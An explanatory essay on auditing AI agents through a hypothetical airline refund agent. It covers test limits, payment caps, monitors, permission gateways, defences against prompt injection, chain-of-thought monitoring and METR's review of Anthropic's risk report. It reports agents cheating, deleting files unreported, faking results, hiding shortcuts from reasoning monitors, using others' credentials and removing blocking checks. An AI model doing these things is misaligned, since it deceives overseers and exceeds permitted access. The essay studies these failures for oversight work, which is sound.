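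Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a real danger for individual requests but a small one for the overall compliance rate. Even if the model were equally likely to comply or refuse on a quarter of the 876 requests, the overall rate would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points.

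All four models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models are as unstable. The requests also came from collections that researchers had assembled, so the average over them isn't a failure rate for any actual service.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers encountered the limits of testing long before language models existed. The conventional target for an airliner's flight controls is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If a system runs for t hours without failing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/t failures per hour. Getting that bound down to one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would shorten this to about 340 years.

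Two papers from 1993 made the general case, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an assessor should believe after a test with no failures. If the assessor starts with no opinion, and so treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without failure the probability of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). On that assumption, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. A 99% chance would require 99,000 hours without failure.

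Butler and Finelli also considered a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write versions of the same program that check each other. If two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000, independently of each other, they fail together in one hour out of ten billion. But programs written separately tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that two versions fail independently takes as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly. An airline that used a second language model to check the first would have the same weakness if both mishandled codeshare flights.

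Refund decisions don't need to be as reliable as flight control, because a passenger who is wrongly refused loses $180 and has some trouble. If 3,000 tests produce no wrongful refusals, the auditor can bound the rate at 0.1%. The fact that testing can't rule out failures matters more when even one would be unacceptable, such as giving someone real help with a biological weapon. After a million tests without such a failure, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still produce 3,000 of them daily.

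### Estimating failures too rare to sample

One way to study rare failures is to test the situations where they are most likely, then weight the results by how often those situations occur. Suppose one refund request in 10,000 concerns a flight across the International Date Line, and the agent gets half of those wrong. A random sample of 1,000 requests probably won't include any. An auditor who deliberately tests 1,000 date-line requests will see about 500 errors. Since only one request in 10,000 is of this kind, these failures add about one error per 20,000 requests to the overall rate.

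This technique is a form of importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling on small models with a method that extrapolates from the model's internal scores. Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both methods did better than plain random sampling. But the auditor has to know where failures are likely, or find out by searching, and the estimate can miss failures elsewhere.

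A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can also calculate the chance that a prompt draws a particular harmful answer, even if that answer never appeared in testing and the chance is one in ten million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how the largest such probability grows as the number of prompts increases. It grew regularly enough for them to forecast harmful behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

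A company that has tried 10,000 prompts can use a forecast of this kind to estimate the risk in ten million. It has to assume that the trend continues and that the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones. An attacker who writes prompts that no ordinary customer would send breaks the second assumption.

### When use stops resembling the test

The rule of three depends on the same assumption. Suppose the airline's agent wrongly decides 0.1% of ordinary requests and 20% of codeshare requests. When codeshares make up 1% of requests, the overall error rate is about 0.3%. Then a partner airline goes on strike, codeshares rise to 30% of requests, and the error rate climbs to about 6%, although the agent hasn't changed. An auditor who had measured the two groups separately could have predicted the effect of this shift, but separate measurements don't help with conditions that no test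 included.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about such conditions from past behaviour. They assume a competent agent, which chooses whatever it expects to have the best result. Its expectations come from an internal model of cause and effect that is right about the effects of every decision in the conditions seen so far. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the model.

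The observer can rule out a decision if some alternative is better under every internal model that fits the observations. The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients are of five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. Types 1 and 4 have one level of blood pressure and the rest have another. The hospital then plans to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the level of types 1 and 4. The table shows which patients do well under the conditions seen so far, and under the new conditions according to two possible internal models of them.

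| Patient type | Seen so far: A | Seen so far: B | New drug, model 1: A | New drug, model 1: B | New drug, model 2: A | New drug, model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share who do well | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

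Both internal models fit everything the observer has seen, but with the new drug, an AI with model 1 would choose B and an AI with model 2 would choose A. Even a million clean tests on the original patients wouldn't show the observer which model the AI has.

The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen those patients at the new blood pressure. These patients make up 60% of the total, and either treatment could work for all, some or none of them. Treatment A might therefore work for between 20% and 80% of all patients, and B for between 40% and 100%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

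Bellot and colleagues proved a general condition for ruling out a decision. In this example, where the AI has no other information about the patient and neither treatment affects blood pressure, the observer can rule out A exactly when

P_B(well, z) > P_A(well, z) + 1 − P(z).

Here z is the new blood pressure level, and P(z) is the share of patients who already had it. P_B(well, z) is the share of all patients who had that level and did well on B, and P_A(well, z) is the corresponding share for A. The left side is the worst result that B could have under the new drug, and the right side is the best that A could have. The numbers in the table don't meet the condition, because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6.

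The condition is easier to meet when the new situation is already common. Suppose 90% of patients had the new blood pressure level before anyone took the drug. Suppose also that 80% of all patients had this level and did well on B, while 30% had it and did well on A. Then B works for at least 80% of patients and A for at most 40%, so the observer can rule out A. Only B remains, which makes the AI strongly predictable. With many possible decisions, an observer might not know what an agent will do but still be certain that it won't take a particular dangerous action.

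This guarantee no longer holds if the observer doesn't know how conditions will change. Bellot and colleagues proved that if both the agent and the observer know only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the past data look like. Observations from several different environments can narrow the possibilities, which is a reason to test an agent under varied conditions.

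Real agents are harder to predict than the one in the theorem. They don't always choose what they expect to be best, and their beliefs about familiar conditions can be wrong. In the medical example, the AI might believe that B is worse than A by up to 40 percentage points. When Bellot and colleagues allowed a modest error in its beliefs about the original conditions, that limit rose to about 55 points. If the agent pursues a goal other than the one the observer measured, and nobody knows how the two are related, past behaviour places no limit on its choices in new conditions.

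### What a cheating rate of 0.8% means

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks when they work as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

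The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The worst, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap. A company choosing between them for similar work has good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra, but it shouldn't expect a failure rate of 0.8%.

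The 0.8% figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it could hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same average, but a customer whose work resembled that scenario would see the 20% rate.

The number of scenarios also limits what the test can show about new kinds of task. Suppose a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, and they were a random sample of the tasks it will meet. The exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 11%, so the model might still cheat regularly on one kind of task in nine. Running each scenario a thousand times wouldn't lower that bound. The scenarios aren't actually a random sample, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them. The company keeps them private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it hard for an outside auditor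 to judge how closely they resemble a customer's work.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating probability of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In Gray Swan's test, the model cheated in 4.1% of runs. Both figures can be correct, since the tests use different tasks. Instructions can also affect the rate. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's authors, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes keep cheating in check. A cheating rate therefore applies to a model given particular instructions and a particular set of tasks.

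Measured rates can also be too low because the tester misses some cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in the records of its evaluations. It checked this monitor against cases that people had identified, but still treats the monitor's results as lower bounds. If a monitor catches 80% of cheating, a measured rate of 0.8% corresponds to a true rate of 1%. The measured rate would also be too low if a model behaved better when it recognized a test.

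To turn a cheating rate into a number of incidents, a customer needs to know how often its agents will have an opportunity to cheat. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so even a low rate leads to frequent dishonest actions. With 50 opportunities a day and a 0.8% chance of cheating each time, an agent would cheat at least once on about one day in three. A customer that accepts this rate still has to decide what the agent will be able to delete, send or pay for when it cheats.

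## Guarantees that hold whatever the model outputs

The airline can limit what its agent pays out without predicting the agent's requests. Suppose the agent also refunds baggage fees on European flights. It can move money only by sending requests to a separate payment service, which rejects any baggage refund above €100. No baggage refund above that limit will go out, even if the model misreads a message, samples an unlikely token or is tricked.

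This limit is an invariant, a statement that holds in every run, whatever the model outputs. If τ(x, s) is the trace that the system produces from input x and seed s, the airline's claim is

for all x and all s, every baggage refund in τ(x, s) is at most €100.

Testing can't establish that every refund amount is checked before payment, because nobody can try every input and seed. This can be proved instead, and the proof is short because it concerns only the payment service, where every refund passes through one piece of code that checks the amount before paying. The proof treats the model's output as arbitrary text, so it still holds if the provider secretly swaps the model. An auditor can verify the proof without the model's weights or a deterministic engine.

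### From one refund to many

The €100 limit doesn't stop the agent from paying €100 fifty times. To prevent that, the payment service has to keep a running total. Let S be the amount already refunded on a booking, and L the limit for the booking, say €300. The service pays a request for amount a only if

0 < a ≤ 100 and S + a ≤ L,

and then replaces S with S + a. The total starts at zero, and no payment can take it past the limit, so it never exceeds €300.

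Small mistakes in the software can break this proof. If the service accepted negative amounts, a "refund" of −€200 would lower the total and make room for more payments. If two chats ran at once when the total was €200, both could read that figure and each pay €100, bringing the total to €400. The service therefore has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. A limit per booking doesn't restrict someone with a hundred bookings, so the airline would also want a daily limit on all refunds.

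In *AgentCap* (2026), an agent can delegate some of its authority to a second agent, whose permissions can't exceed the first agent's in actions, duration or budget. The airline would also need its agents to share one total budget, since three agents with separate budgets of €300 could pay out €900.

A cap can't ensure that a refund was deserved. The agent could pay €40 to a passenger who never paid a baggage fee. The payment service could prevent this by checking the booking record for the fee, although the record might be wrong. It can't do the same for a goodwill voucher, because whether a passenger deserves one doesn't depend on a fact it could look up.

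### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

1. Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone.
2. If the beginning of a run breaks the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
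3. Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. They state that some bad thing never happens, such as a baggage refund above €100.

"Every justified claim is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because however long a passenger has waited, the payment could still come tomorrow. The monitor can therefore never detect a violation. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor blocks everything a seller might do after receiving payment except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Rules that compare runs, such as a requirement of determinism, also fall outside the class because they fail the first condition.

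A requirement to pay a claim eventually becomes a safety property once it has a deadline, because a claim that must be paid within seven days is late on the eighth. But Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce such a rule, since time passes even if the monitor stops the program. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent, called "controllable" (not in Kalman's sense), from those it can only observe. Some rules about time are then enforceable. For example, a monitor can ensure that no refund goes out more than 90 days after purchase by blocking refund payments after that point.

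A monitor that can also hold back actions or insert its own can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. For example, the airline's software could pay any claim that the agent approved but left unpaid.

Schneider's theory assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and that the program can't tamper with it. In practice, a program may have many ways of doing the same thing, some of them obscure. If the airline's agent can also issue travel vouchers or use the bank's website, the limit in the payment service doesn't apply to those actions.

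### Restricting the form of the output

Software can also use constrained decoding to restrict the text that a model produces. At each step, the software finds the tokens that could still lead to an output of the required form, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and picks from those that remain. The required form is often specified by a JSON schema, which lists the fields of a data record and their permitted values. The airline's schema might require an amount and a decision, either "approve" or "refuse". According to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), OpenAI and other companies support such schemas in their services.

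A completed output will then match the parts of the schema that the tool supports, though a reply that reaches its length limit may be cut off before it is complete. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested the technique on 99 requests for structured data. Models did best when the software enforced the exact schema, less well when it enforced only the general rules of JSON, and worst with no restriction.

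The effect on accuracy depends on the tool. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) reports a test of a Gemma model in which the baseline scored 0.73 and four tools, including the paper's own, scored between 0.73 and 0.80. The same schema can produce different outputs in different tools, partly because JSON Schema doesn't specify where spaces may go. An auditor who wants to replay a decision therefore needs to know which tool the airline used.

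An output that fits the schema can still be the wrong decision, and the schema can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives "unclear" a probability of 90%, "approve" 6% and "refuse" 4%. If the schema allows only the last two, the software rescales them to 60% and 40%, and the log records an ordinary decision. The airline should include "unclear" in the schema and send those cases to staff.

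### Checking permissions outside the model

Developers often write an agent's permissions into its instructions, but models don't reliably follow them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models and found rates of unauthorized tool calls from 48.5% to 68.5% when nothing filtered the tools. The best prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited the rest, but up to 37% of adversarial attempts still succeeded. The rate of unauthorized calls fell to 0% when a separate program hid forbidden tools from the model and checked every call.

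That zero holds for any model, because the program rejects a forbidden call no matter what makes it. It requires genuine login credentials and a list of tools that nobody has tampered with. The program doesn't protect against an agent that passes work to another agent with broader permissions.

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, made a similar service generally available on 3 March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. The rules are written in Cedar, a language without loops or stored state, so other software can analyse them mathematically.

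AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows why this analysis helps. A rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. A developer changes the exception to cover only orders of more than 200 items. The analysis detects that the new rule is more permissive, even though the extra condition looks stricter. For example, the new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old one would have blocked.

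Cedar rules can't store anything, so they can't keep a running total of refunds. The airline would have to enforce its cumulative limit in the payment service or have another program supply the total. Rules can also differ from what their writers meant. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500. This mistake does little harm, but a proof that the gateway enforces the rule as written wouldn't reveal it.

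Fixed rules suit a refund agent better than a general assistant, which needs different permissions for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules for each task and propose changes as the agent gathers information. A separate program compares the old and new rules by exact logic. If the new rules allow nothing the old ones blocked, they take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker manipulates the model that writes the rules.

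Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward the whole inbox. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks.

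That test simulated a careless user by automatically approving every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each request, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. These success rates are test results, not guarantees. The invariant covers only the growth of permissions, so Progent can't prevent harm that an agent can do within the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent allowed to refund €100 can still refund it to the wrong passenger.

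### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the two apart. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. It never reads untrusted material.
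2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails and other untrusted text and returns only the items that the plan asks for, such as a booking number.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, fixed rules check the labels and allow or block the call.

An email that contains the text "pay €100 to this account" can't add a payment to the plan, but it might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number for a payment already in the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) therefore distinguishes an attacker's control over which actions happen from control over the data those actions use. CaMeL's labels address control over the data. For example, a rule can require that the account number come from the booking record.

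CaMeL is designed for trusted users, but the airline's users are passengers, who may lie. The airline would have to write the plan itself and treat passengers' messages as untrusted data.

This protection makes agents less useful. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with no attacks, it completed 49. Of the 48 failures, 22 happened because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might often have avoided these. CaMeL's rules blocked most of the other 26.

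In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured separately how much the rules reduce task completion. Their system, FIDES, also labels data as trusted or untrusted. The table shows the percentage of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
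| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In a separate test with attacks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without rules. With the rules enforced, none succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

The rules stop the ordinary agent from completing so many tasks because a single untrusted message makes its whole conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids much of this by storing untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the text. The planner can also send a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the text, and the text can then influence the planner by only one bit through the answer. But many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the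 rules are meant to prevent.

A better model raises the completion rate without affecting the guarantee. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

FIDES blocks direct copying of secret data, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data from its choices. Guaranteeing against this would require comparing runs with different secrets. Costa and colleagues consider such a guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially stop the agent from taking any publicly visible action after using a tool that might read secret data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that strong guarantees about information flow are also difficult in CaMeL, because its plans are written in a restricted form of Python and inherit features from it. A simpler, purpose-built language would help.

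CaMeL writes its plan before it acts, so other software can check the plan in advance. Schneider's limits don't apply to such a check, because they concern monitors that see only the steps taken so far. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the plan into a map of its possible paths and checks that all of them follow the rules, including rules that something must eventually happen. The airline could require every refusal to lead to a staff review. If a path included a refusal without a review, CaMeLoT would show that path to the model and prompt it for a new plan.

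Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent on a computer-security team. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result doesn't indicate how often real plans would break those rules. The check also covers only the plan, so a staff review that the plan includes won't happen if the program that forwards cases to staff fails.

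### What a partial guarantee is worth

The most important requirements may be impossible to write as invariants. Software can check amounts, recipients and the order of steps, but nobody has an exact rule for a fair decision or an honest explanation. Nikolaou and colleagues cite research showing that software can enforce a substantial share of clearly specified requirements, but that finding doesn't cover vague ones.

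When a monitor can't enforce a requirement, it can sometimes enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information leaks work this way. For example, the airline could remove passengers' names from everything the model receives, so the agent can't base its decisions on surnames. This doesn't guarantee fairness, because a passenger's wording or itinerary may still suggest where she comes from.

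A partial guarantee also makes the remaining risk easier to measure. Suppose 3,000 clean tests show, with 95% confidence, that the agent grants undeserved baggage refunds on at most 0.1% of requests. With the €100 cap, the expected loss is at most 10 cents per request, or €1,000 a day for 10,000 daily requests. Without a cap, the tests would put no limit on the loss, because a single undetected error could pay out a million euros. If the airline also limits total baggage refunds to €5,000 a day, it can't lose more than that on them, even if the tests were unrepresentative.

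For the same reason, a log isn't enough. Christoph Bieselt of the firm Dayy argues this about AI agents in banking in *Ihr Audit-Log rettet Sie nicht* ("Your audit log won't save you", IT Finanzmagazin, 2026). A log records what happened, but an examiner may also ask which actions were possible, which were excluded, and what excluded them. If the rules exist only in the prompt, the honest explanation of a decision is often that the model interpreted the prompt that way. Bieselt doubts that this alone would satisfy the German or Swiss financial regulator, and calls for binding limits that apply before or during an action.

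This is a practitioner's opinion, not a regulator's ruling, but the airline's logs have the same problem. A year without a baggage refund above €100 could mean that the limit works, or that there is no limit and the agent never tried to pay more. The auditor can find out by reading the payment service's code and sending the service a request for €101. The auditor still needs the log to show that the limit was in force on a particular day, and to check decisions that no limit covers, such as refusing the passenger's $180 refund.

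## Where observation fails

Even if the airline's log of the $180 refusal is complete, unaltered and includes the reasoning the model wrote before replying, the auditor could still be wrong about why the agent refused. And however many such logs the airline keeps, they may misrepresent how the agent behaves elsewhere, or a person may see them too late to help.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

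Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this text could help an observer. Developers usually reward a model for its final result, so training changes the reasoning only through its effect on that result. A model's reasoning may therefore still show an intention to cheat after the model has learned to keep that intention out of its answers.

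*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a test of this idea on agents that write software. The researchers used GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, to look for reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut the task's designers didn't intend. With access to the agents' reasoning, GPT-4o did much better than a monitor given only their actions and outputs. The agents often plainly wrote how they planned to get around the task.

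Reasoning is *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour, and *faithful* if it includes everything that led to the answer. It can be monitorable without being faithful. If the airline's agent writes "I'll skip the flight lookup", a monitor can catch the shortcut even if the text omits other influences on the decision. The OpenAI paper leaves open whether chains of thought are fully faithful.

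An auditor can test faithfulness by extending the experiment on the airline's two templates, in which template 15 accounted for about 43 of the agent's 45 refusals. Suppose the templates differ only in a sentence asking the agent to keep refund costs down, and the agent's reasoning mentions costs in just 9 of the 45 refusals. In the others, it gives the delay as under three hours. The sentence then caused at least about 34 refusals without appearing in the reasoning. Anyone who read one of those logs would think the agent had misread the flight record, and the airline might try to fix that instead of the template.

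This experiment can reveal only the influences that somebody thinks to vary. It also can't confirm that a stated reason was the real one, since the agent may mention costs in its reasoning in a run where it would have refused anyway.

A failed run can leave a record that looks like success. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a simulated research project in which Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized interventions in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. In one run, the model altered files to make an experiment appear to work, although it had never applied the treatment being tested. The researchers chose scenarios to find failures, and they warn against ranking models on 20 runs each.

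### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, October 2026), the safety report for a new model, describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, come from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

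Anyone who judged the model by its wording would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse. Signs of shortcuts rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it openly mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking-related words fell much more than that, which suggests that the model also used fewer of these words when it mentioned a shortcut, or when it took none.

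In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. This supports the view that the penalty caused the silence, though it's only one comparison.

The result makes sense in terms of a distinction drawn in *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*, between reward that depends only on a model's output and reward that depends only on its reasoning text. Suppose the airline trains its agent by awarding one point for each case that passes an automatic check. Careful work passes 70% of the time. Skipping the flight lookup fools the check every time. The airline then deducts c points whenever the reasoning mentions skipping the lookup, so the average rewards are:

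| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Looks up the flight | 0.7 |
| Skips the lookup and writes that it did | 1 − c |
| Skips the lookup and doesn't mention it | 1 |

If c is more than 0.3, careful work earns more than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut still earns the most. A larger penalty doesn't change this, because it never applies to silent shortcuts. Silent shortcuts may take a while to appear in training, since models tend to begin by writing out the important steps of a hard problem.

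The airline would do better to deduct points for the missing lookup itself, which the log of tool calls shows regardless of what the model writes. But many shortcuts don't leave such a clear sign, and for those the model's reasoning may be the best evidence. Penalizing the model for shortcuts revealed in its reasoning is like punishing employees who write "didn't check the flight" in their case notes, which will lead some to start checking flights and others to leave out the note.

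*The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts how OpenAI's researchers found that, with enough training pressure, models learned to hide their intentions in the chain of thought. Google avoids training directly against its monitors because of the same danger, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report.

A policy against such training works only if engineers carry it out correctly. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents at another company and says they can mislead observers in two ways. A monitor may miss misbehaviour altogether, or people may see it but take it for an honest mistake because the reasoning looks innocent. If a company uses such a model's reasoning to start training the next one, the new model may partly inherit the problem. The critique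 also notes that Anthropic's argument that risks are low doesn't rely much on monitoring written reasoning, so these incidents weaken that argument less than they otherwise would.

Even without a training error, models differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than all current models, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. According to thezvi, Argon can also often evade monitoring of its reasoning, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. An auditor therefore has more reason to trust the reasoning on a task that the model could hardly complete without writing out the steps than on a refund decision under a three-hour rule, which the model could make without them.

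### Cases that nobody examined

Even accurate records can mislead the airline if it reviews an unrepresentative selection of them. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 500 refunds in a year and wrongly grants another 500. Half of the passengers it wrongly refused complain, and none of those it wrongly paid do. If the airline reviews only complaints, it finds 250 errors, all of them against passengers, and concludes that the agent is too strict. If it then loosens the instructions, the agent will wrongly grant even more refunds.

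AI companies have a similar problem when they monitor their own models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company's observations depend on the work its models do and the failures its monitors can detect. Internal use reflects the habits of OpenAI's researchers, so the findings may not apply to other users. Safeguards also remove some evidence, because nobody learns what the model would have done after a blocked action.

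Tests can cover situations that rarely arise in normal use, but models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges that this may happen more often than researchers believe. Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. In one OpenAI study, some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped to compare models even though they did not accurately predict the rates in real use.

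To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another language model simulates the tools' replies, using the recorded calls and a snapshot of the files. An airline could do something similar with last month's refund requests before switching to a new model.

OpenAI also uses AI agents that search for failures by adjusting the task after each attempt. These searches found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks blocking their progress, or invented replacement records without telling the user. A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because the agents create the conditions that cause it.

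### Estimating what the monitors missed

The number of failures in a record is a minimum, and an auditor wants to know how far it is below the true number. One way to estimate the gap comes from ecologists, who count the fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch has marks.

Suppose the airline has two monitors that check the same chats for skipped lookups. One finds 60 cases and the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second monitor found half of what the first one found, so it probably finds about half of all cases, which puts the total at

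60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together the monitors found 80 different cases, so they probably missed about 20.

This works only if the monitors miss cases independently. If both look for admissions in the reasoning, neither will find silent shortcuts, and the estimate of 100 will cover only those the model mentions. At the silent share that Google measured at the end of its training run, the true total would be about 157. The auditor should combine monitors that use different evidence, such as one that reads the reasoning and one that checks the tool calls. If some failures leave no sign in either, the estimate will still be too low, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the monitors' counts.

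### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A central issue in an October 2026 review of Anthropic's safety claims was whether a clean record understates the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals partly with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims or in ways that its developers didn't intend. The company argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It thought that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It relied partly on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

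METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This reassurance gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that the relevant capabilities will change suddenly as models grow.

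Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose an auditor is 80% sure that a model is safe before an assessment that clears 95% of safe models. If the assessment also clears 60% of dangerous models, a pass raises the auditor's confidence only to about 86%. If it clears just 5% of dangerous models, the same favourable report raises that confidence to about 99%.

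The reviewers drew on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that the company had withheld from the public. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the omissions made the public version too reassuring, and its readers couldn't have known that.

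METR based its review entirely on the internal report, so it couldn't compare Anthropic's account with the underlying logs. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used the private report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The terms of the review allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers could at least know whether an important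 part of the evidence was missing.

### Finding out too late

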